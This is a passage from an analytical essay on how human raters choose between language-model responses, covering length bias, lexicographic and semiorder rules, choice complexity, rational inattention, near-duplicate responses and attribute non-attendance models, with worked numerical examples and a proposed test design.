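Checking many attributes for the pattern makes false positives even more likely. If a rater chooses by coin flip in five pairs, and the responses in each pair differ on twelve unrelated attributes, the chance that every choice favours more of a given attribute, or every choice favours less of it, is 1 in 16. The chance of this happening for at least one of the twelve is 54%. With ten pairs, it falls to about 2%.

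### What the rule predicts for model responses

If raters judge by length first, correctness should matter only when two responses are about equally long. If they judge by correctness first, length and formatting should matter only when they see no real difference in correctness. A weighted sum predicts neither pattern, because every attribute always contributes to the judgment. A direct test would be to plant an error in one response and vary the difference in length between the two.

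A semiorder also predicts that length decides the choice only when the difference in length exceeds a threshold. Above that threshold, a lead of 1,000 words has no more effect than a lead of 200. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study behaved a little like this, since their preference for the better response, which was nearly always the longer one, hardly changed with the size of the gap.

The lawyers can't all have put length first, or the longer response would nearly always have won. But a minority who did could explain the results. If about 27% of the lawyers always chose the longer response, and the rest disregarded length and preferred the excellent response about 60% of the time, the excellent responses would win roughly 70% of comparisons when they were longer and 44% when they were shorter, which is what Yang and colleagues found. The figures would be the same if every lawyer gave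 length a moderate weight that levelled off as responses grew longer.

The most distinctive prediction is that a rater's preferences can go round in a circle. Imagine a rater who puts length first with a threshold of 100 words, then prefers fewer errors:

| Response | Words | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0 |
| B | 380 | 1 |
| C | 460 | 2 |

A and B are close enough in length to count as tied, and so are B and C, so the rater decides both pairs on accuracy, choosing A over B and B over C. But C is 160 words longer than A, so the rater chooses C over A. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can represent these three choices.

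Tversky produced such cycles with gambles. The chance of winning ranged from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24, and the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 as the chance rose. Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as a shaded part of a disc, so small differences in the chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected people to choose by the prize when two gambles were similar and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. From 18 students, he selected eight whose early choices fit this pattern, and six of them showed cycles in later sessions. One explained that he took the higher prize when the chances differed only slightly.

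The expected pattern was less common when the differences were larger, as a threshold would imply. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed it with the original gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the gaps between the chances of winning.

Researchers still dispute how strong this evidence is. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined Tversky's data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argue that nobody has unambiguously shown that individuals have cyclical preferences. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues report in *Violations of transitive preference* (2024) that an early correction to Tversky's statistical test left only one of the eight students with clear cycles, while a later analysis found strong evidence of cycles in six.

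Even clear cycles would not prove that people use a semiorder. Ranyard and colleagues show that cycles can also arise when people weigh differences against each other, if the importance of a difference doesn't grow in proportion to its size. In Tversky's data and four replications, such a model fitted about 20% of participants significantly better than a threshold model did. Birnbaum (2010) tested a variant of the semiorder called the priority heuristic in four further studies. Most people combined information from several attributes, and very few showed the cycles that the heuristic predicts. Cycles in Arena's votes would be even harder to interpret, because the votes come from different people.

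### Inferring the order from choices

Analysts don't have to rely on perfect records to look for lexicographic rules. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, present a method called LORI that estimates priorities from noisy choices. It replaces the single score of a reward model with several scores in order of priority. For each score *i*, the probability that A is significantly better than B is

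*P*ᵢ(A better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*ᵢ(Δᵢ − *ε*ᵢ))).

Here Δᵢ is A's lead on that score, *ε*ᵢ is the threshold and *α*ᵢ determines how consistent the choices are. Swapping A and B gives the probability that B is significantly better, and whatever remains is the probability of a tie, *P*ᵢ(tie). With two scores,

P(A beats B) = *P*₁(A better) + *P*₁(tie) × *P*₂(A better).

If both scores tie, the choice can be treated as a coin flip. With a single score and a threshold of zero, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

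Suppose the first score is length in hundreds of words, with *α* = 2 and *ε* = 1, and the second is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with *α* = 4 and *ε* = 0.5. Raters would then prefer a correct answer to an equally long wrong one 83% of the time, close to the 82% in the weighted-sum example. If the wrong answer were 200 words longer, they would prefer the correct one only 11% of the time, compared with 62% under the weighted sum. An analyst would need pairs with a wide range of length gaps to tell the two models apart.

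LORI estimates the scores, their order and the thresholds together, so the analyst does not have to decide in advance which attribute comes first. Hüyük and colleagues tested it on two healthcare problems. In one, they simulated an expert comparing cancer treatments, whose first priority was keeping the patient's white blood cell count high enough and whose second was shrinking the tumour. LORI correctly predicted 92.4% of new choices, against 89.1% for a similar method with only one score. A single score can therefore predict the choices of an expert with lexicographic priorities nearly as well, while misdescribing how the expert makes them.

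The other problem used US liver transplant records. In LORI's results, the patient's need took priority over the expected benefit. If one patient's expected survival without a transplant was more than about 65 days shorter than another's, almost no difference in benefit could reverse the choice. The single-score method implied that a large enough difference in benefit could always reverse it.

An analyst could fit the same model to a preference dataset, with scores that depend on length, formatting and independently checked correctness. But it would estimate one order of priorities for all raters. If some raters put length first and others put correctness first, the analyst would have to combine the model with something like a latent class model, and would need many choices from each rater.

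## The view that hard comparisons change how raters choose

On this view, the way a rater chooses depends on choice complexity, which is how hard the comparison is. A rater might weigh every difference between two short recipes, then go by length when comparing two pieces of tax advice that each run to two pages. The accounts so far treat a person's way of choosing as fixed, so that the same rater always weighs everything, always ignores correctness or always puts length first.

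Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest (2001), in *Complexity and Accuracy in Consumer Choice*, distinguish complexity due to the size of the task, such as the number of options and attributes, from complexity due to difficult trade-offs. Comparing two long responses is a large task. Raters face a difficult trade-off when one response is correct and the other is wrong but better organised, even if both are short.

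According to *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks*, some economists let complexity change the scale of a choice model, which multiplies every attribute's weight by the same factor, and others let it change the weights on particular attributes.

### Noisier choices or different weights

In the running example, with weights of 1.5 on correctness and 0.5 on each extra 100 words, raters choose the correct answer 62% of the time when the wrong one is 200 words longer.

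If a difficult subject halves the scale, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25, the log-odds fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and raters choose the correct answer 56% of the time. More noise would bring that share closer to half, but never below it.

Now suppose the difficulty cuts the weight on correctness from 1.5 to 0.5 but leaves the weight on length unchanged. The log-odds become 0.5 − (2 × 0.5) = −0.5, and raters choose the correct answer 38% of the time. The table shows both cases for other lengths.

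| Wrong answer is longer by | Easy comparison | Half the scale | Lower weight on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 words | 82% | 68% | 62% |
| 200 words | 62% | 56% | 38% |
| 400 words | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| *Extra words that offset an error* | *300* | *300* | *100* |

More noise moves each answer's share of choices towards 50%. This helps the correct answer when the incorrect one is 400 words longer, because raters would otherwise usually choose the longer answer. Only a change in the relative weights of correctness and length creates a length bias, because raters then accept an error in exchange for 100 extra words, when they would require 300 in an easier comparison.

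The difference also affects whether a developer can solve the problem by collecting more votes. With a 200-word gap and half the scale, a majority of 101 raters would pick the correct answer about 90% of the time, but with the lower weight on correctness, it would do so less than 1% of the time.

Hard comparisons probably change the weight raters give to some attributes more than others, because correctness is harder to check in harder subjects and longer texts, while length is just as easy to see.

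### Measuring difficulty by entropy

To test whether hard choices are noisier, an analyst needs a number for how hard each one is. Swait and Adamowicz (2001), in *Choice environment, market complexity, and consumer behavior*, took one from information theory. If an ordinary choice model predicts that a person will choose option *j* with probability *P*ⱼ, the entropy of the choice is

*H* = −Σⱼ *P*ⱼ ln *P*ⱼ.

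Entropy is zero when one option is certain to be chosen. It is highest when all options are equally likely, at 0.69 for two options and 1.39 for four. In the running example, it is 0.48 if the two answers are equally long and 0.66 if the wrong one is 200 words longer.

The scale *μ* then depends on entropy. With *V*ᵢ for the weighted sum of option *i*'s attributes,

P(choose *i*) = exp(*μV*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*μV*ⱼ), where *μ* = exp(*θ*₁*H* + *θ*₂*H*²).

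If *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are both zero, *μ* is 1 and this is the ordinary model. The squared term lets the effect of difficulty change direction.

The model is based on the idea that a person who makes no effort sees no difference between the options and picks at random. More effort makes the differences clearer, but people have a limited amount of it and use more when choosing well matters more to them. Swait and Adamowicz suggest that people put more effort into choosing a dinner than a brand of cola. By the same logic, an annotator who will never use either response has little to gain from studying them, other than keeping the job.

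An earlier working paper, *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, reports results for ten datasets, four of real choices and six from surveys. Entropy had a statistically significant effect on the scale in eight of them:

| As entropy rose, choices became | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Noisier, then more consistent | Commuting in São Paulo, courier services, apartments, orange juice |
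| Steadily more consistent | Yogurt, moose hunting sites, two surveys about camp sites |
| No significant change | Canoeing sites, bundles of orange juice |

The effect could be large. According to the coefficients estimated for the orange juice survey, all the weights shrank to about 42% of their original size as entropy rose from zero to 0.54, then returned to full size by 1.09.

In half of the eight datasets, people became more consistent as entropy rose, so these results don't support a simple rule that harder choices are noisier. Swait and Adamowicz suggest that people may have tried harder, or that options with high entropy were so close in value that there was less to disagree about. They also assumed that everyone had the same tastes, and they acknowledge that some of the apparent change in scale might be differences in taste.

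Entropy is also a poor measure of what makes model responses hard to compare. In the running example, a wrong answer that is 600 words longer than the correct one wins 82% of the time, so the entropy is 0.48, the same as when the two are equally long. In the model, the two comparisons are equally easy, although one involves far more reading. Entropy depends on how many options there are and how evenly they are matched, but not on the work of finding out what they contain. *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* describes a similar problem in a survey that asked people how hard each choice was. The usual measures of complexity didn't fully explain their answers.

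Later studies looked more directly at survey design. In *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, DeShazo and Fermo (2002) studied how complexity affects the consistency of people's choices. In *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, Chung, Boyer and Han (2011) let the scale depend on the number of questions and the number of options per question.

### Switching strategy

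A model in which complexity changes only the scale can't detect a change in relative weights, because it assumes those weights are constant. Swait and Adamowicz (2001), in *The Influence of Task Complexity on Consumer Choice*, dropped that assumption. They used a latent class model, like those for attribute non-attendance, but let each person move between classes from one question to the next.

The working paper behind that article, *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection*, sets out the details. An unobserved score *Y* determines which class a person is in when they answer a question:

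*Y* = *α*₁*H* + *α*₂*H*² + *α*₃*C* + *α*₄*C*² + *α*₅*HC* + noise.

Here *H* is the entropy of the current question. *C* is the total entropy of the earlier questions, a rough measure of how much work the person has already done. Two cut-off points divide the range of *Y* into three classes, each with its own attribute weights.

The data came from 280 shoppers who made 3,942 choices among cartons of frozen orange juice, which differed in brand, grade, sweetness, pack size and price. The three classes of shoppers fitted the choices better than one, two or four classes. In one class, shoppers used all five attributes. In another, they used only a few features of particular brands. In the third, they mostly went by brand and sweetness, in effect avoiding sweetened and generic juice.

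At the start of the survey, people were most likely to use all the attributes. As they answered more questions, they became more likely to go by brand and sweetness. Harder questions had a similar effect once entropy passed about 0.6. This suggests that people simplified as they went along, although the model estimates how common each way of choosing was at each point and doesn't track individuals switching between them.

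If paid raters behave like these shoppers, the weight on length should grow over a long session while the weight on correctness shrinks. Visitors to Arena who cast one or two votes should show less of this shift. But the survey evidence on fatigue is mixed. Swait and Adamowicz cite some studies that found it and one that found very little, and people can also get better at a task with practice. They had earlier reported, for products from orange juice to camp sites, that complexity affected how noisy choices were but did not change the weights.

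An eye-tracking experiment also suggests that people ignore more of the information as the amount increases. Grebitus and Roosen (2018), in *Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity*, varied the numbers of options and attributes for two groups of just over 100 people each. Participants ignored significantly more attributes when they had more options, and Grebitus and Roosen recommend showing two options instead of four. Most rating interfaces already show two, but each option in the experiment was a short list of product attributes, far less than a page of text.

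### Why trade-offs are hard

In economics, Shubatt and Yang (2024) give a more precise account of what makes two options hard to compare in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, starting with phone plans. A plan at $11 a month and $3.45 per gigabyte is almost obviously better than one at $10.95 and $4.45. It is much less clear whether a plan at $32 a month and $1.60 per gigabyte is better than the $10.95 plan, because the customer has to weigh a higher fixed fee against cheaper data.

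Their measure of how easy a comparison is divides the overall difference in value by the sum of the separate differences:

ease = |*w*₁Δ₁ + *w*₂Δ₂ + …| / (|*w*₁Δ₁| + |*w*₂Δ₂| + …).

The ratio ranges from 0, when the advantages and disadvantages cancel exactly, to 1, when one option is at least as good on every attribute. In the running example, the correct answer leads by 1.5 on correctness and trails by 1 on length, so the ratio is 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2. In the simplest version of the model, raters choose the better option with a probability of 50% plus half the ratio, which is 60% here.

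Shubatt and Yang tested the idea on large sets of choices, including some in which the experimenters had set the value of each attribute and so knew the right answer. People who faced the same problem twice were 15 percentage points more likely to change their answer on the problems with the hardest trade-offs than on those with the easiest. Their model explained 70% of the predictable variation in choices between goods with several attributes.

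When there are only two options, difficulty in this model makes people's choices less reliable but doesn't bias them towards either option, so it would produce no length bias. This assumes that people have no reason to favour either option before they compare them. Raters who treat length as a sign of quality do have such a reason, and they should rely on length more when they find the text hard to judge.

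The model also implies that a correct answer should be easiest to recognise when the wrong one matches it in every other way. This makes sense for train fares, but two responses that differ only in one date are easy to compare only if the rater knows which date is correct. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that their measure does not allow for some advantages being easier to see than others.

### Close and hidden differences

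Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, deals with advantages that are hard to see. In this model,

log-odds of choosing A = *η* + *β* × *D*.

*D* is A's true lead, the difference in value the rater would find after taking in everything relevant. Attention, *β*, multiplies the true lead and is zero or greater. The default, *η*, is a tendency to favour one response because of its position, its format or the rater's expectations, and it doesn't depend on attention.

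Noisier choices and changed weights are both special cases of this formula. Suppose raters wouldn't care about length if they were fully informed, so the correct answer's true lead is 1.5. But suppose they lean towards the longer answer by 1. The table shows how often raters choose the correct answer at three levels of attention.

| Attention | With the lean towards length | Without it |
|---|---|---|
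| 1 | 62% | 82% |
| 1/3 | 38% | 62% |
| 0 | 27% | 50% |

Less attention only adds noise if the rater doesn't have the lean. If the rater does, it has the same effect as cutting the weight on correctness from 1.5 to 0.5, and a completely inattentive rater produces the same 27% as one who ignores correctness.

The formula comes from rational inattention, a theory in which people decide how much information to take in by comparing its benefit with the effort. In the standard version, a rater maximises the expected value of the choice minus *κ* times the amount of information processed, where *κ* is the effort per unit of information. Attention equals 1/*κ*, so doubling that effort halves attention. Xing treats the formula as a simplified description inspired by the theory, since it follows exactly only under special conditions. *Discrete choice in marketing through the lens of rational inattention*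 (2023) applies the same theory to shoppers and finds that which attributes they ignore should depend on the options in front of them. For example, a shopper who usually checks prices might not do so when all the products look equally cheap.

Xing's main point is that a nearly even vote can have two causes. The two responses may be close, meaning almost equally good, or the difference may be hidden, meaning that one is much better but raters have trouble seeing why. A true lead of 0.1 with an attention of 1 gives log-odds of 0.1, and so does a true lead of 2 with an attention of 0.05. In both cases the better response wins 52.5% of the time, and a reward model learns that the two are almost equally good. That is a serious mistake if the worse response contains a subtle but dangerous error.

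Collecting more votes is an expensive way to deal with hidden differences. Xing derives a lower limit on the number of votes needed to tell which response is better. For log-odds of 0.1 and a 10% risk of error, the limit is about 256 votes, and it would fall to about 64 if raters were twice as attentive. These figures assume no default. If a strong enough default favours the worse response, no number of votes will help. Votes alone also can't separate the true lead from the effects of attention and the default.

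### How uneven attention can reverse a ranking

Even if there is no default and most raters get every pair right, the Bradley–Terry model can still rank the responses in the wrong order. In Xing's example, three responses have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and raters pay much more attention to the difference between B and C than to the others:

| Pair | True lead | Attention | Log-odds | Better response wins |
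|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. When every pair comes up equally often, the Bradley–Terry model in effect ranks responses by their total wins. It therefore ranks B above A, even though A beats both of the others, because B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%. The best-fitting scores are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C.

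This could happen if B and C share a structure, so that raters quickly see which is better, while A takes a different approach that is hard to compare with either. The reversal also shows that extra noise can make a ranking that combines many pairs wrong if some pairs are much noisier than others, even though it can't turn a majority against the better response in a single pair.

If scores could reproduce the votes exactly, the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C would equal those of A over C. In this example, the first two add up to 2.4, but the log-odds of A over C are 0.4. Xing calls the part of the log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce "cyclic", although nobody's preferences in the example are circular. This part accounts for 31% of the sum of the squared log-odds.

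Xing then measured this share in an Arena dataset of 57,477 votes on 64 models. After excluding ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 non-tied votes, 15,001 votes on 32 models remained, and the cyclic share was 4.2%. Some of that is chance, because win rates based on a limited number of votes never fit a Bradley–Terry model perfectly. In 2,000 datasets simulated from such a model, the share averaged 2.5%, and only about 0.8% of the datasets had a share as high as the real one.

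No single set of scores fits these votes, but the misfit is small, and it isn't clear that attention caused it. Each win rate combines many raters and many prompts. If programmers and poets prefer different models, their combined votes can fail the check even if everyone reads carefully. Arena also chose which models to compare, and the analysis takes those choices as given. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the result weakened to p = 0.06, and it lost significance altogether when the data also included rarely compared pairs. Xing describes the finding as consistent with uneven attention, but also with other explanations.

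A second dataset gives clearer evidence that some people detect the same difference better than others. In a laboratory task, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of a given difference on the log-odds of a correct answer was six times as large for the most sensitive participant as for the least. Judging angles is a perceptual task, however, so the gap between raters of text could be larger or smaller.

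### More than two responses

The usual model of how raters choose among several responses extends Bradley–Terry. It assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the chances of choosing any two responses doesn't depend on which others are shown. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how this fails when some responses are nearly the same. Suppose half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If the options are "dog", "cat" and "feline", half should still choose "dog", but the model predicts that a third will.

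Xu and colleagues tested the consequences with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. Annotators simulated with GPT-4 chose an informative answer about 70% of the time, and a reward model trained on pairs correctly scored the informative answers higher. When the annotators instead chose from one short answer and three informative ones, they still picked an informative answer about 70% of the time, but a reward model trained on these choices tended to score the short answers higher.

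The three informative answers split 70% of the choices, so each gets about 23%, while the short one gets 30%. The model scores the short answer higher by ln(30/23.3) = 0.25. With three short answers and one informative one, each short answer would get 10%, and the model would score the informative one higher by ln(70/10) = 1.95, more than twice the 0.85 that pairwise comparisons would give. An analyst could therefore find a length effect in either direction even if the raters' tastes never changed. The experiment used a single question and no human raters, but the problem follows from the model's assumption and would also arise with human choices.

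Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into several pairwise comparisons could help, though they warn of other flaws. The most obvious method, which counts the chosen answer as beating each rejected one, doesn't work here. Out of 100 choices among three informative answers and one short one, the 70 for an informative answer produce 70 wins over the short one, but the 30 for the short answer produce 90 wins over informative ones. Asking raters to rank all four answers would fix this, because the 70 who prefer detail would put all three informative answers above the short one, producing 210 wins against 90.

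Extra options can also change what raters choose. Suppose there is a third answer, C, which is the long wrong answer, B, with 100 words cut. Raters who value length as in the running example can see at once that B is better than C, but they find it hard to compare either one with the correct answer, A. Shubatt and Yang's model predicts that people will value B more highly once they see it is better than C, and that most will choose B over A if those two are hard enough to compare. Marketing researchers call an option like C a decoy.

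Near-duplicates can cause trouble even when raters only ever see two responses at a time. Shubatt and Yang's formula gives these win rates for the same three answers:

| Pair | Ease of comparison | Better response wins |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.2 | 60% |
| A over C | 0.5 | 75% |
| B over C | 1 | 100% |

If a developer collects votes only on A and B, A, the correct answer, ranks first. If the developer adds C and compares all three pairs equally often, A wins 67.5% of its comparisons and B wins 70%. The Bradley–Terry model then ranks B, the long wrong answer, first, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B.

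Language models often produce near-duplicates, because repeated answers to the same prompt tend to cluster around a few ideas and styles. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) therefore proposes that adding a response very similar to an existing one should hardly change the learned scores, and proves that standard reward models don't meet this requirement. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a remedy that weights the training data so that a cluster of similar responses doesn't gain influence from its size. The remedy is guaranteed to work only if raters' preferences change gradually as the text changes. That condition fails when two medical answers differ by one digit in a dose, because the texts are almost identical but a careful rater would strongly prefer one of them.

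## Whether choice data can tell these views apart

When a choice model estimates a weight near zero on correctness, raters may have ignored correctness, or considered it and cared only a little. Economists have argued about this for over a decade because the standard models of non-attendance can't easily separate the two. The difference matters because pointing out an error might change a rater's vote only if the rater hadn't noticed it.

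### The same votes from different raters

In the running example, when 40% of raters attend only to length, the correct answer wins 48.1% of the time against a wrong answer that is 200 words longer. It wins equally often if every rater attends to correctness but gives it a weight of 0.92 instead of 1.5. One vote per rater on pairs like this cannot distinguish the two populations, however many raters vote.

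The views begin to predict different results when each rater votes twice. In the mixed population, 26.1% of raters pick the correct answer both times, compared with 23.1% in the uniform one. About 540 raters would be enough to detect that difference in 80% of samples.

But people's tastes also vary. Suppose half of all raters give correctness a weight of 1.64 and the other half give it 0.19, so that nobody ignores it:

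| Population | Correct in one pair | Correct in both of two | Correct in all of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% ignore correctness | 48.1% | 26.1% | 15.2% |
| Everyone gives it a weight of 0.92 | 48.1% | 23.1% | 11.1% |
| Half give it 1.64, half 0.19 | 48.1% | 26.1% | 15.5% |

An analyst can't distinguish the first population from the third with two votes per rater, and would need about 26,000 raters to do it with three. Worse, if the analyst had two votes per rater from the third population, knew the weight on length, and fitted a model that included a class of raters with zero weight on correctness, they would conclude that 40% of the raters ignore correctness.

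*The confounding effects of consumer heterogeneity on model-based inference of attribute non-attendance* (Yoo, 2012) uses simulated examples to explain the problem. A latent class model approximates a spread of tastes with a few points. If the analyst fixes one of those points at zero, people with weak preferences can end up there, so its share can include people who did not ignore the attribute.

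### Freeing the weight fixed at zero

Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, looked for this problem in three travel surveys. The usual model gives each attribute two possible weights and fixes one of them at zero, but they estimated both. If many people really ignored an attribute, the estimate of its second weight should still be close to zero.

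When the lower weight was estimated instead of fixed at zero, it was distinguishable from zero for 13 of the 18 attributes across the three surveys. One survey asked 368 British rail and bus commuters to make ten choices each. The usual model implied that 44% ignored the fare and 79% ignored crowding. With both weights free, the lower weight on the fare was −0.85, which is small beside the −11.7 for other commuters but clearly different from zero. The lower weights on the survey's other attributes were also clearly different from zero, except the one on a free text-message service about delays.

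The fit also improved much. In the commuter survey, freeing six weights raised the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the observed choices) by 106, whereas six useless parameters would raise it by about 3 on average. The gains in the other two surveys were 133 and 137.

Hess and colleagues then built a model with room for both explanations. It keeps a class with a weight of zero, but the weights of everyone else follow a continuous distribution, as in a mixed logit. The table shows how the estimated share of people ignoring some of the attributes changed:

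| Survey | Attribute | Usual model | With varied tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail and bus commuters | Fare | 44% | 0% |
| Rail and bus commuters | Crowding | 79% | 0% |
| Rail and bus commuters | Average length of delays | 81% | 48% |
| Rail commuters | Fare | 39% | 16% |
| Rail commuters | Free wifi | 94% | 80% |
| Airline customers | Fare | 25% | 9% |
| Airline customers | Refund for unused tickets | 81% | 72% |

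The figures that stayed high are mostly believable, since many travellers have no use for wifi or refunds. The 16% of rail commuters who still seem to ignore the fare are harder to explain. Hess and colleagues suspect that people ignore the cost more in surveys than in real life.

Non-attendance may still be real, since in all three surveys the combined model fitted significantly better than a mixed logit without a zero class. The estimates also depend on the shape of the distribution. Hess and colleagues chose a lognormal, which can place many people just above zero and a few very far from it. Some of the people placed just above zero may have ignored the attribute entirely, so the combined model may undercount non-attendance.

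The criticism also applies to newer work. Hindsley and colleagues classified 45% of their anglers as ignoring every attribute. Some of those anglers may have cared a little about everything, or cared a lot but chosen erratically.

### Evidence that some people do ignore attributes

Arora and colleagues used the same kind of combined model to study 202 community health workers in Ethiopia. Each worker answered seven questions, choosing between two hypothetical jobs or staying in their current one. The usual model implied that all of them ignored salary, 83% ignored workload and 70% ignored the quality of the health facility. When tastes could vary, the figures for salary and facility quality fell to zero, and the figure for workload fell to 68%. Keeping the zero class for workload significantly improved the fit over a mixed logit.

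The salary result is hard to take at face value in either model. Even in the combined model, the median weight on an above-average salary was only about 0.02, and workers seemed to prefer a below-average salary to an average one. Arora and colleagues think some of them misread "20% below average" as 20% above. When an attribute has so little influence, the predicted choices are almost the same whether everyone ignores it or everyone gives it a tiny weight.

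The broadest comparison favours keeping non-attendance in the model. In *When Zeros Count*, Yegoryan, Guhl and Paetz (2023) fitted five models to data from ten settings. The models variously allowed for varied tastes, non-attendance, both or neither. They found non-attendance in all ten settings, including simple and high-stakes choices. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Yegoryan, Guhl and Paetz (2022) reported that leaving out non-attendance often made predictions worse, including predictions of choices not used to fit the models.

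Yegoryan and colleagues also found that leaving out non-attendance makes estimates of how much people differ too high for some attributes and too low for others. Suppose nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, but only 60% of raters attend to correctness. If those raters all give it a weight of 1.5 and the rest give it zero, the standard deviation of the weights is about 0.73. A model without a separate class for zero weights would treat this spread as a difference in taste.

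The opposite happens with layout, because some raters like lists and others dislike them. If half of the raters who care about lists have a weight of +0.5 and half have −0.5, the standard deviation among those raters is 0.5. If 40% of all raters ignore layout, the standard deviation across all raters is 0.39, which makes raters look more alike than those who care about layout are.

Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters prefer paragraphs to lists, but their estimate doesn't allow for a group of raters who ignore layout. If 30% of raters ignored it, the same average and spread of preferences would imply that only 6–7% prefer paragraphs. Nobody has estimated what share of raters ignore layout.

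### Saving effort or not caring

Even a weight of exactly zero doesn't show whether people skipped the attribute to save effort or didn't care about it. In *Decision heuristic or preference?*, Heidenreich, Watson and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these reasons by comparing people who should have found the choice easier with people who should have found it harder.

They surveyed managers in Britain's National Health Service about a service that helps employers deal with concerns about a doctor's performance. Of the 443 managers who gave usable answers, 330 had contacted the service before. Those 330 should have needed less effort to compare packages of support, so if people ignore attributes to save effort, they should have ignored fewer than the other managers did.

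Managers who knew the service ignored more attributes. Only 5% of them attended to every attribute, compared with 17% of the others. They were also three times as likely to ignore advice (37% compared with 12%), which they had probably received. The share who ignored clinical assessments, which few managers had ever used, differed by less than one percentage point between the groups. In discussion groups held before the survey, some managers said that the advice had not helped or that they could handle such cases themselves. Heidenreich and colleagues conclude that the difference between the groups reflects preferences.

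I find the comparison of the two groups more convincing than the percentages. The model used the same weight for an attribute for everyone who attended to it, so managers who valued advice only slightly may have been counted as ignoring it. Managers also weren't assigned to the two groups at random, and only 113 were new to the service.

An equivalent study of raters would compare people who know a subject with people who don't. If raters ignore correctness to save effort, experts should ignore it less. But people can also learn from experience to ignore things, as some of the managers seem to have learned to ignore advice.

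### Why more votes don't settle it

Xing proves a more general result about what votes can reveal. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing a response equal a default plus attention multiplied by the response's true lead. The proof shows that for any true values and any levels of attention an analyst cares to assume, some set of defaults reproduces the observed win rates exactly:

default = observed log-odds − (attention × assumed true lead).

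A win rate of 48.1% for the correct answer corresponds to log-odds of −0.08. All four of these accounts fit it:

| Account | True lead of the correct answer | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters see the error but lean towards the longer answer | 1.5 | 1 | −1.58 |
| Raters half notice a more serious error and have the same lean | 3 | 0.5 | −1.58 |
| Raters notice nothing that matters | 1.5 | 0 | −0.08 |
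| The wrong answer really is slightly better for them | −0.08 | 1 | 0 |

If we assume there are no defaults, the majority can never favour the worse response, but the size of the lead remains unknown. Xing points out that a bigger reward model or more votes of the same kind would not help.

However, the proof lets the default and the level of attention differ freely from one pair to the next. Choice models avoid the problem by ruling that out, for example by assuming that a rater gives correctness the same weight in every pair. Their conclusions depend on such assumptions, which analysts can only partly check.

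Decision times can help too. In the experiment with tilted bars that Xing reanalysed, people took an average of 2.2 seconds to choose when the two bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their decision times therefore gave information about the size of the difference, which a single choice gives almost none of. The pattern may be weaker for raters, because the time they take to read a page of text also depends on other things.

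### A test an analyst could run

No published study appears to have fitted a non-attendance model to people's choices between language-model responses. An analyst who wanted to do so would need data with

- an identifier for each rater and several choices by each one
- a measure of correctness that doesn't come from the raters themselves
- length, layout and correctness that vary independently, so that the correct answer is sometimes longer, sometimes shorter and sometimes the same length
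- errors that range from one wrong date to an answer that is wrong throughout.

Varying the number of errors widely can help more than collecting extra votes. Suppose the two populations that were hard to distinguish each compare a correct answer with an equally long one containing ten errors, and every error counts the same. The correct answer wins 80% of the time in the population where 40% of raters ignore correctness, and 93% of the time in the one where half the raters give each error a weight of 0.19. The second figure is higher because ten small effects add up to a large one. Fewer than 100 votes would usually reveal the difference.

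A rater who overlooks one wrong date may well notice ten. Similarly, Hess and colleagues point out that in surveys, an estimate of non-attendance applies only to the range of values that respondents saw. Analysts should therefore report how the share of raters who ignore errors changes with the number of errors, not just one overall share.

With such data, the analyst could fit these models in turn:

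1. A weighted sum with the same weights for everyone.
2. A mixed logit.
3. A latent class model with a zero weight on correctness for some raters, then the same model with that weight free.
4. A mixed logit with an added class that ignores correctness.
5. Versions of the best model so far in which the weight on correctness can also depend on the gap in length, or on how much text there is and how hard the subject is.

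Choice models with more parameters nearly always better fit the data used to estimate them, so the analyst should hold back some of each rater's choices and compare how well the models predict them. The table lists the results that would favour each view.

| View | Results in its favour |
|---|---|
| Raters weigh everything | The mixed logit predicts as well as the larger models. The freed weight is clearly above zero, and even the least concerned raters respond to more serious errors. |
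| Raters ignore some attributes | A large zero class remains after tastes are allowed to vary. Its members choose by length or layout however many errors there are. |
| Raters decide on one attribute and stop | Correctness matters only when the answers are about equally long, or length matters only when they are equally correct. Individual raters' preferences go round in circles. |
| Hard comparisons change how raters choose | The same rater gives correctness less weight relative to length when the texts are longer or the subject is harder. If all the weights shrink together, difficulty only adds noise. |

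The last two views are easy to confuse because longer answers tend to differ more in length. A rater who stops checking facts when there is too much to read could seem to be putting length first. The data should therefore include pairs of long answers that are close in length, such as 1,000 and 1,050 words, and pairs of short answers in which one is proportionally much longer than the other.

Even if the zero class were large, researchers would have to tell its members about the errors to find out whether they minded them.

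### Which datasets would do

None of the datasets described so far meets all the requirements:

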